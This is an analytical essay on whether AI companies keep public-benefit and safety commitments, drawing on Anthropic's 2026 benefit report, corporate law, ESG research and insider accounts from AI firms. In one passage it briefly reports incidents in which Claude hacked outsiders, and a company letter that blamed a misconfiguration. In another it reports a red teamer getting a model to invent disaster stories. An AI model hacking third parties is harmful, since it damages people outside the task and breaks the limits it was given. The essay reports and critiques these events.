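In October 2026, Anthropic published the first of what it says will be annual accounts of its progress. Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page divides the charter's purpose into five "pillars", each worded as a state of the world that the company hopes to help bring about. The table separates what someone could count under each pillar from what would remain a matter of judgement.

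| Pillar | Open to counting | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Tests run, faults found and fixed | Whether powerful AI can be used without severe, irreversible harm |
| AI safety is a universal practice backed by law | Companies with safety policies, laws passed | Whether the practices are safe |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | The technical lead of democracies | Whether they use it to serve the public and promote peace |
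| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Economic growth | Whether people are freer to pursue a good life |
| Everyone shares AI's benefits | Users by country and income | Whether the benefits are "transformative" |

The first pillar is the closest to the promises in safety frameworks, and no count could show that Anthropic had achieved it. The others include things that Anthropic does not control, so it is hard to say how much credit or blame the company deserves.

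In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's claims on faith, and offers figures. Defenders used the company's Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

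These opening figures count useful things that people have done with the product, and most belong under the last two pillars. The security figure is the closest to safety, but it counts flaws found. The number of flaws that software makers then fixed would be a better measure of whether anyone was safer. None of the figures records a failure by Anthropic. The only shortfall among them is in health care in Burkina Faso, where more than 6,000 women came for prenatal care but only 1,762 gave birth with a health worker present.

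Anthropic has admitted mistakes less formally. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic, published a list of the company's failings, and Dario Amodei wrote a long reply. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of them better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later walked the letter back. A benefit report that listed such episodes under the first pillar each year would be more informative than another large number, because readers could see whether the episodes were becoming rarer or more serious.

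The report still gives space to subjects that are harder to measure. Going by its table of contents, it has twelve pages of assessment and two of commentary from the trustees. The two pillars on safety take up six of the assessment pages, and the other pillars get two each. If Anthropic were simply shifting its attention to what it can count, safety would probably get less space than prosperity.

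The pillars may also make conflicts between purpose and profit look rarer than they are. Selling Claude to more people in more countries could count as progress on the fourth and fifth pillars, and staying ahead of Chinese rivals could count as progress on the third. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". That is most likely to happen under the first pillar, where the evidence is weakest.

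### What investors are told

On the opening pages of its registration statement, Anthropic tells investors that the law requires it to "balance" profit, its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. It does not promise that the mission will come before profit, and it lists its governance structure among the risks of buying the stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted in June that the duty to balance these interests might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

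Mowshowitz, who closely read the parts of the filing he considered relevant, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will take other measures to slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic tells investors it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. That expectation would give the company a strong commercial reason not to pause, whatever its charter requires.

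The most specific promise from this period is about money. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anyone will be able to check the 5 percent. The board may also choose to add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations or pay people whose jobs AI disrupts. That could do a lot of good without making a model any safer, so the fund's size is not a measure of the first pillar.

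### Protection or permission

Supporters of the form argue that it protects directors who want to give up profit for a public purpose, and court rulings have occasionally made that protection necessary. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had set up partly to preserve its public-service culture, because they were not using it to benefit stockholders. Under another Delaware case, *Revlon* (1986), directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price. This rule applies to Gadinis's Twitter example. Even if the directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, his offer was too high for them to refuse, but a benefit corporation's directors could have refused it.

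Outside such cases, directors of ordinary companies are already free to delay a product or refuse a customer if they believe it will help the company in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them. In his reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei listed choices that he said had been very costly to Anthropic, including strong biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, although he thought other considerations had forced some of the decisions. These choices are evidence that the leadership will sometimes accept losses for safety, but only weak evidence that the legal form made the difference, since an ordinary company could probably have defended every one of them as good for its reputation.

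The evidence better supports the view that the benefit corporation form merely permits directors to pursue a public purpose. The same law would have protected Anthropic's directors if they had skipped the delay or weakened the safeguards, provided they had considered the decision first. Companies failed to file even the simplest reports until someone threatened their status, and the strictest duty in any of these cases, OpenAI's, came from public officials with the power to block a deal. A purpose in a charter may still matter by attracting staff and directors who believe in it, but that effect depends on those people staying.

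A company can also drop its public purpose. Since 2020, Delaware has let companies give up benefit status by an ordinary charter amendment, which by default needs a board resolution and a majority of the votes. At Anthropic after the offering, the founders' single share would carry enough votes for that majority, so the main obstacle would be the directors the Trust appoints.

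## Environmental and social reporting: what disclosure and targets did

A company with a public purpose in its charter usually has no agreed way to measure progress toward it. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting is the largest attempt to provide one. Companies publish figures such as their emissions, injuries and workforce make-up, and rating agencies turn these into scores that investors can compare. If companies neglect these goals because nobody can measure them, ESG reporting should reduce that neglect.

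### How far rating agencies disagree

An environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating is useful to investors only if it depends more on the company than on the agency that rates it. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ESG ratings of five prominent agencies, so one agency's ratings account for only about 37 percent of the variation in another's. Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely.

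Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, looked for the causes of the disagreement. They sorted 709 indicators from six agencies into common categories, and then separated three kinds of difference:

- scope, or which subjects an agency covers;
- measurement, or how it assesses each subject;
- weight, or how much each subject counts towards the total.

Suppose two agencies score the same company out of 10. Agency A covers carbon emissions and labour practices, and weights them equally. It gives the company 9 for emissions, and 7 for labour practices because the company has a good written policy. Agency B also gives it 9 for emissions, but judges labour practices by the number of lawsuits from employees and gives it 3. Agency B also covers lobbying, where the company gets 3, and gives labour practices double weight. The table shows each step from A's score to B's.

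| Step | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A's method | (9 + 7) / 2 | 8 |
| Judge labour practices by lawsuits (measurement) | (9 + 3) / 2 | 6 |
| Add lobbying (scope) | (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 | 5 |
| Count labour practices twice (weight) | (9 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 | 4.5 |

Measurement accounts for 2 points of the 3.5-point gap between the agencies, scope for 1 and weight for 0.5. Berg and colleagues found similar proportions in real ratings, attributing 56 percent of the disagreement to measurement, 38 percent to scope and 6 percent to weight.

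Investors could have corrected for different weights by applying their own, but weights were not the main source of disagreement. Differences in measurement are harder to correct for, because the agencies give different answers to what looks like the same question. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the company's scores in particular categories. An agency may therefore give a company it views favourably credit for labour practices that it would mark down at another company.

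Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that the ratings still contain some information, especially in how they relate to stock returns. But they opposed requiring all agencies to use one method, because this would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies could learn to manipulate it.

### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. Since 1997 the Roundtable had held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The new statement committed the signatories to all their "stakeholders", including employees, suppliers and communities. It promised, among other things, to "protect the environment by embracing sustainable practices", but it set no numerical targets or deadlines.

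In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 documents from 128 listed American companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose, to see what changed in the next two years. Most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. Many companies updated their guidelines after signing, but almost none changed how they described the company's purpose. Shareholders of 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most told shareholders or regulators that signing had not required any change.

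The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, wrote on the statement's first anniversary that companies had kept their commitments. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) gave a more detailed defense in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They agreed that the statement did not reject the priority of shareholders, and pointed out that almost 70 percent of the listed American signatories had incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect directors of ordinary companies to serve stockholders. They argued that chief executives used the statement to tell investors what they believed, and that a signature carried some information because an insincere executive was more likely to be embarrassed later. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher ESG scores, and their scores for treatment of employees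 and communities later improved.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, used official records of law-breaking instead. They compared 141 publicly listed signatories with companies of similar size in similar industries. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, and their carbon emissions were no lower and sometimes higher. The signatories did not improve relative to the other companies after signing, although Raghunandan and Rajgopal cautioned that it was too early to rule out later improvement.

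Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that agencies gave the signatories higher ESG scores, so the same companies could have better scores and worse legal records. These results therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. The withdrawals from Russia are better support for the Roundtable because they do not depend on ESG scores, but the difference in withdrawals was small.

By July 2021 Boeing was no longer on the list of signatories, but most companies could leave their names on it, as decoupling theory predicts for vague promises.

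### Funds and bonuses that depend on ESG measures

Investors who care about social goals might put more pressure on companies than a general statement does. In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (2022), Raghunandan and Rajgopal studied 147 American mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018. They compared the companies these funds held with those held by 2,428 ordinary funds from the same financial institutions.

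The ESG funds held companies that broke labour and environmental laws more often and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Yet these companies had higher ESG scores on average. This seems to be because the scores rose with the amount of ESG information a company chose to publish, but were unrelated to its legal record or actual emissions. A company could therefore improve its score by publishing more about its emissions without cutting them. The funds also charged higher fees and earned lower returns.

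Some legal scholars, however, have concluded that ESG funds generally offer what their labels suggest. Whether they do depends partly on the measure used, since the funds do hold companies with better ESG scores. It also depends on what the funds promised. A fund might aim to avoid companies whose environmental problems could lose it money, rather than to help the environment. Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested this possibility by reading the prospectuses of the 25 largest funds. In 22, they found language that treated ESG matters as a reason to choose or avoid a company, without mentioning financial consequences.

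Companies have also tied executives' pay to ESG goals. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined the 97 American companies in the S&P 100 index and found that 52.6 percent used such goals to set the chief executive's pay for 2020. Only about a quarter of these companies disclosed how much the goals counted, and most of those tied between 1.5 and 3 percent of total pay to them. Bebchuk and Tallarita objected that a bonus for a few countable goals could draw attention away from other interests of the same employees or communities, which is known as the multitask problem. They thought it a more serious problem that outsiders could almost never tell whether an executive had earned the bonus. Ira Kay, a pay consultant, accepted several of their criticisms in his reply, *The Perils and Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022).

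Under the multitask model, a small bonus is appropriate when the measure is poor, so its size alone is not a sign of bad faith. How often executives meet their ESG targets is more suspicious. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, collected pay disclosures from S&P 500 companies in 2023. Executives missed all their financial targets 22 percent of the time, but only 6 of 247 companies, or 2 percent, reported missing all their ESG targets. Missing every target is less likely when there are more of them, which could account for part of the gap. But companies that met their ESG targets did not go on to get better ESG scores, so Badawi and Bartlett concluded that weak oversight was a better explanation than excellent performance.

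The evidence from outside the United States is more mixed. Efing, Ehmann and colleagues, in *All Hat and No Cattle?*, found that most ESG measures in European executives' pay left a lot to the board's discretion and had little effect on the payout. Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, found that the use of these measures varied between countries, industries and companies in ways consistent with their use as an incentive. Emissions also fell at companies that had linked pay to climate goals, according to a summary of their work in the Stanford review *Feet to the Fire*. Emissions are harder to dispute than a board's judgement, but those companies may already have been planning to cut them when they changed the pay.

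### Mine safety and carbon emissions in annual reports

Two other groups of researchers found that companies behaved better when the law made them show investors figures that were already public.

The American mine regulator had long published each mine's safety record. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to repeat these records in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to do this with other mines. Both groups had the same safety inspectors and their safety records were already public, so any difference that appeared after the change was probably due to the financial reports.

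At mines covered by the rule, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent and injuries fell by 13 percent relative to other mines, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, which summarises a draft covering 151 mine owners. In an earlier version of the research, both reductions were about 11 percent. Christensen and colleagues also found signs that productivity fell, which suggests a trade-off between safety and productivity. Share prices reacted when companies disclosed citations, and including citations in financial reports seemed to make investors more aware of them.

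The rule thus made the safety record easier for investors to see without adding any information to it. Owners then gave safety more attention, which is good evidence for one part of the neglect explanation. Inspectors issue the citations, so owners could not improve the figures just by recording fewer. Inspectors can also cite a hazard before it has hurt anyone, which makes citations closer to the near-miss indicators used in refineries than to a simple injury rate.

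In 2013, Britain introduced a similar rule for carbon, requiring listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Before that, finding a company's total direct emissions in Europe meant looking up each power station or steel mill in a public register and working out who owned it. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) calculated companies' emissions this way for 2009 to 2018 and compared the British companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe.

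The rule reduced the British companies' emissions by an estimated 8 percent or so relative to those of other European companies. The British companies' gross margins did not change significantly. Companies that operated across many sites, countries and lines of business cut their emissions less.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14 to 18 percent. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16 percent using other data. Downar and colleagues used emissions figures that independent reviewers had verified in the same way before and after the rule, but these covered only direct emissions from European sites. A company that shut its own generator and bought electricity instead would appear to have cut its emissions, even if that electricity was just as dirty.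 The same law introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the reduction.

Both rules required companies to report harms that officials could already measure. AI companies could also be made to report some figures, such as how often an important safeguard failed. But the mine owners copied their figures from a government inspector's records, and few such records exist for AI. AI companies would have to count their own failures, and a company that checked less carefully might find fewer and look safer.

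### Emissions targets that disappeared

Reporting emissions is different from promising to cut them by a certain date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. The data on these targets came from a voluntary survey by CDP, which collects companies' climate data. Each target covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions of a given type and ran for more than three years.

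Jiang and colleagues counted a target as missed if the company still reported it in 2021 but had not reached it, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting it before then without reaching it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Press releases about the outcome | Companies in the news for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

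More than three times as many targets disappeared as openly failed. For example, Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Some targets disappeared because companies replaced them with more ambitious ones, and on average the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets. But they had been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. Where the target was for total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could check the outcome using the company's own figures, and found that 63 percent would have missed. If that rate held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200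 avoided reporting a failure, and the true share that missed was about 28 percent rather than 8.5 percent.

The 88 companies that told CDP they had missed their targets were often less open in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found reports for 78 of these companies. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed".

Investors and the press hardly reacted when companies missed their targets. Share prices did not move significantly when the news came out. The companies' environmental ratings and the tone of their press coverage did not worsen significantly, and shareholders did not submit more proposals. Press coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target even if it later missed it.

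Kraft Heinz and FedEx were possible exceptions. After the press reported that they had missed their targets, their shares did 5.8 and 4.2 percent worse than expected, respectively, over roughly the next two weeks. Both then received environmental proposals from shareholders. Two cases prove little, since other news could have moved the shares. But all three companies whose missed targets the press covered had admitted the failure in their own reports. The risk of similar consequences gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about targets they miss.

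The escape explanation accounts for much of this. In the energy industry, only two companies openly missed their targets, but about 39 percent had targets that disappeared. Disappearances were also more common in countries that required environmental reporting or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there faced more pressure to succeed, so dropping a target was less damaging than missing it. They add that companies in other countries may have reported successes less reliably. If the pressure explanation is right, it fits the British result, and compulsory reporting can push a company both to cut its emissions and to abandon a target it expects to miss.

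Cost probably contributed, because targets disappeared more often in industries with high emissions, where cuts are difficult. Neglect explains less, because the survey asked about active targets every year and the sample excluded companies that stopped answering it altogether.

Almost a third of these targets disappeared even though they had a figure and a date, so a number alone evidently does not stop companies from dropping a promise. The results do not show that numerical promises disappear faster than verbal ones, because Jiang and colleagues did not track verbal promises for comparison. They also relied on companies' own reports.

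Outside attention may help keep companies to their targets. Those whose emissions got more press coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. Only about a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks, and several groups compare each new version with the last, so a missing number is more likely to be noticed than one missing emissions target among a thousand.

### Pledges withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

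Some later withdrawals were much more open. In 2020, BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to 25 percent in 2023, then abandoned it in February 2025 and said it would increase production instead. By then, BP's shares had done worse than its rivals', and an activist investor had bought a stake. The same month, the bank Wells Fargo dropped its targets for emissions from the businesses it finances, saying the conditions the targets depended on had not come about. Both companies gave up specific figures and gave public reasons. Cost and competition explain BP's decision well, although a company that had honestly changed its mind about the speed of the energy transition might have done the same.

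Companies retreated faster from diversity goals. The share of S&P 500 companies that used diversity measures to set executives' pay fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, according to *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics* (Kerber, 2025). Governance Intelligence put the 2025 figure higher, at 35 percent, but also described a steep decline. Kerber's sources attributed the change to pressure from conservative activists and the Trump administration.

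Companies also stopped publishing the underlying numbers. HR Dive (2025) reported that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing how many of their managers were women fell from 71 to 55 percent in a year. The share that disclosed nothing about the racial make-up of the board rose from 2.5 to 34 percent. These figures had become risky to publish because critics could use them as evidence against the company, although they were no harder to measure than before. An AI company might similarly stop publishing a safety figure that began to attract lawsuits or political attacks, even if its staff still relied on it.

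Airbnb removed all its "stakeholder" measures from executives' annual bonuses for 2026, leaving only revenue growth and profit margins. Its executives had scored 100 percent on all of those measures in 2025 (proxypro, 2026, *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?*). If the goals were as easy as those scores suggest, removing them may have changed little.

*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that about a fifth of the proposals that came to a vote at the 2026 annual meetings opposed ESG policies, and none passed. Shareholders were therefore not voting for the retreat, but they also gave no environmental proposal a majority in 2025 or 2026, so executives who dropped a climate pledge had little reason to fear a vote to restore it.

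## Interviews and insider accounts from technology companies

A company's published figures show what it did but not how its staff came to do it, so researchers have interviewed employees whose job is to make technology less harmful. Most of them work on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency, and few work on catastrophic risk.

### Launches, quarterly goals and reorganisations

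*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct account of the pressure to make work measurable. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at large technology and consulting firms. Colleagues usually liked the teams' aims, but the teams had little authority and had to rely on persuasion.

Ethics workers tended to run into trouble when their advice threatened a launch date. Morgan (a pseudonym), a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model, when almost any serious advice meant a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage.

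Many interviewees also talked about "North Star" metrics, the main figures a company's teams are supposed to improve, such as revenue or monthly users. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, said that quarterly goals get in the way no matter how much people want to do a good job. Someone once advised him that everything would change if he persuaded the chief executive to make an ethics measure a North Star metric.

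James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money from engagement, meaning how much people use a product. His team studied whether to add friction to make the product safer, and had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by adding the friction. James never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company went on favouring engagement. Ali and colleagues add that staff spent time trying to measure goals that may not be measurable, instead of working on practices that would probably have helped.

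James also had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Frequent reorganisations are hard on people who depend on personal relationships, because they have to rebuild them each time their contacts move.

People in different jobs described these pressures, which is good evidence that they exist. The interviews can't show how much safety work the pressures displaced, because Ali and colleagues had no comparison group of teams with easily measured goals.

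### Why prevention loses out in routine decisions

A made-up example shows how the pressure could work even if nobody thinks safety is unimportant. A social media company tests a change that halves a rare and serious harm, from two cases per million users every two weeks to one. The change makes the product slightly less convenient, which reduces use by 0.5 percent. The company gives the change to a million users for two weeks and compares them with a million users who don't have it.

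If people visit ten times a fortnight on average, with a standard deviation of ten, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.14 percent, so the company will see the loss of use clearly. But it should expect only one serious case in the group with the change and two in the other. In about 39 percent of such tests, the group with the change would have at least as many cases as the other group by chance. For a billion users, the change would prevent about 1,000 serious cases a fortnight, but the test would show hardly any sign of this benefit.

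The result then passes through the company's ordinary routines:

- At the launch review, managers see the lost use and ask the safety team to prove that the change is worth it, as James's managers did.
- A product manager who has to raise use by 1 percent that quarter would give up half of the gain by accepting the change.
- At promotion time, a product engineer can point to a launch and a higher number. The safety engineer can say only that nothing happened, which is also what would have happened if there had never been any danger.
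- After a reorganisation, a new manager inherits the numerical goals but may never hear why the old team wanted the change.

Two studies report concerns that ethics work is hard to fit into staff performance reviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) report that meetings of people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley companies nearly always included a discussion of how to get some measure of ethics into annual staff reviews.

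### Other causes in the same interviews

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of adequate metrics was one of their biggest challenges. But some considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than having none. Staff in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks or new users, even though these measures may have had little to do with that work.

The interviewees also gave reasons unrelated to measurement. Many said their organisations acted mainly when they feared bad publicity. Some would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company following rules that "don't even exist" would be at a disadvantage. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said their main problem was a lack of support from leadership.

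*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. That figure measures how often researchers reported the problem, not how many companies had it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments, so the figure is weak evidence about the cause.

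The review found that startups gave responsible-AI work less support than large companies did. Startups' shortage of money and time is a more plausible explanation than leaders' distance from the work, because startup founders can easily ask the people doing it.

Second, privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to privacy law. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees also described privacy and security reviews as a model. A law gives managers a reason to protect a goal even if they have no good measure of the harm.

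Deng and colleagues also found progress. Companies had created specialised jobs, and many had made fairness testing more routine. In a few studies, good documentation counted towards employees' performance targets. This solves part of the promotion problem, but it rewards documentation, which is easier to assess than whether a product is safer. Practitioners in several studies worried that their work was turning into box-ticking, much as one would expect from Power's account of auditing.

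### Facebook's news feed

Facebook's internal documents recorded decisions as people made them, so they don't rely on memory as interviews do. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages and gave them to regulators and journalists in 2021.

Since 2018, Facebook had ranked posts in its news feed partly by a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The Wall Street Journal, which published the first stories based on the documents, reported that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. The company's researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

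In April 2020, Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of users would reshare. An employee who briefed Mark Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The change could therefore launch only if it barely lowered MSI, the company's engagement score, regardless of how much it improved safety.

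Facebook's researchers had already measured some of the harm, so the company was not simply neglecting something it couldn't measure. It had figures on both sides, but treated only one set as a condition for launching. Haugen told a Senate committee that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision", and added that this was itself a decision. By her reasoning, the executives who chose the metric are responsible.

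Sometimes the expected trade-off did not exist. The Washington Post reported that Facebook cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020, after years of internal argument. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. A company that waits for proof of a benefit may also overestimate what it would lose by acting.

Facebook said that the documents gave a selective picture. Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit before safety, and pointed out that it had adopted the 2018 formula knowing that people would spend less time on the site. But the documents suggest that Facebook was worried about a fall in comments and other interactions, which the formula was meant to reverse.

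Haugen also objected that, after the 2020 presidential election, Facebook had broken up her team, which worked on elections and other civic matters. Facebook replied that it had merged the team into a larger one so that its work would reach further. An outsider would need to know what happened to the team's projects to judge who was right.

### Red teams and AI researchers

Studies of people who test AI models for danger are much rarer. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who work on or close to "red teaming", attacking a model to find its failures. One red teamer got a model to invent stories about weather disasters. Managers at first thought the stories might bring in visitors from social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, referring to the team that defends the model.

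These managers could see the team's results and did not like them. This fits Meyer and Rowan's idea that organisations avoid inspecting themselves too closely, and it counts against the assumption that making safety work more visible always wins it support. However, this is only one man's account, and most of the people in the study tested for everyday harms such as bias.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The interviews were about AI that can do AI research, not how companies treat their safety teams, but they also covered "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A forecaster at a nonprofit thought it unavoidable that "the more concrete your red line, the more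 decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy.

Together, the two remarks describe the same trade-off Wijen saw in sustainability standards. One current employee also praised company leaders for raising the risks themselves and encouraging staff to think about them. If that is typical, leaders at these companies know about the danger, and the problem has some other cause.

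### What departing employees blamed

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's supply.

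Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that they would accept delays to releases if the company needed more time to meet its safety standard.

Leike blamed leadership and priorities, not a lack of measures. Computing power is one of the easiest things for an AI company to count, so OpenAI's leaders could have known how much his team was getting. Product teams may have received more of it because their results were easier to show, but Leike did not say so.

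In July 2024, other OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

A similar complaint followed in April 2025. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, summarises anonymous reports that OpenAI had cut testing of its main models from months to days. Some tests also used an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

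Automation could explain some of the reduction. But the insiders also said that testers had once needed two months of a six-month period to find dangerous abilities. Faster automated tests might produce more results than before and still miss something that takes people two months to find.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig quit OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers.

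Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing*, 2026). He doesn't say in the quoted passage where the pressures came from, so it is compatible with every explanation except perhaps honest learning.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged the risks and admitted that it had no clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI, according to the AI-generated summary of *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The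 Straits Times, 2026), but this does not answer the charge that it was racing. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that within days, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This makes Coxon's emphasis on competition more credible, because a company that feared losing ground would want its rivals to slow down too.

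None of these departing employees blamed a lack of measures, although ethics staff often did. The setting may explain part of the difference. Ali and colleagues asked about obstacles inside organisations, which invites answers about quarterly goals, while someone writing a public resignation letter is more likely to talk about a dangerous race than about promotion criteria. Still, these accounts support cost and competition as explanations much better than they support neglect of unmeasured goals.

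### Who speaks and who stays silent

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 157 did not take part. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but so may people who trust their employer not to punish them. The interviews could therefore overrepresent or underrepresent the problem, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

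Confidentiality also affects what people say after they leave. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which according to AIWI put about $2 million at risk, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public in 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI said it would release former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose so much is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about why OpenAI made its decisions.

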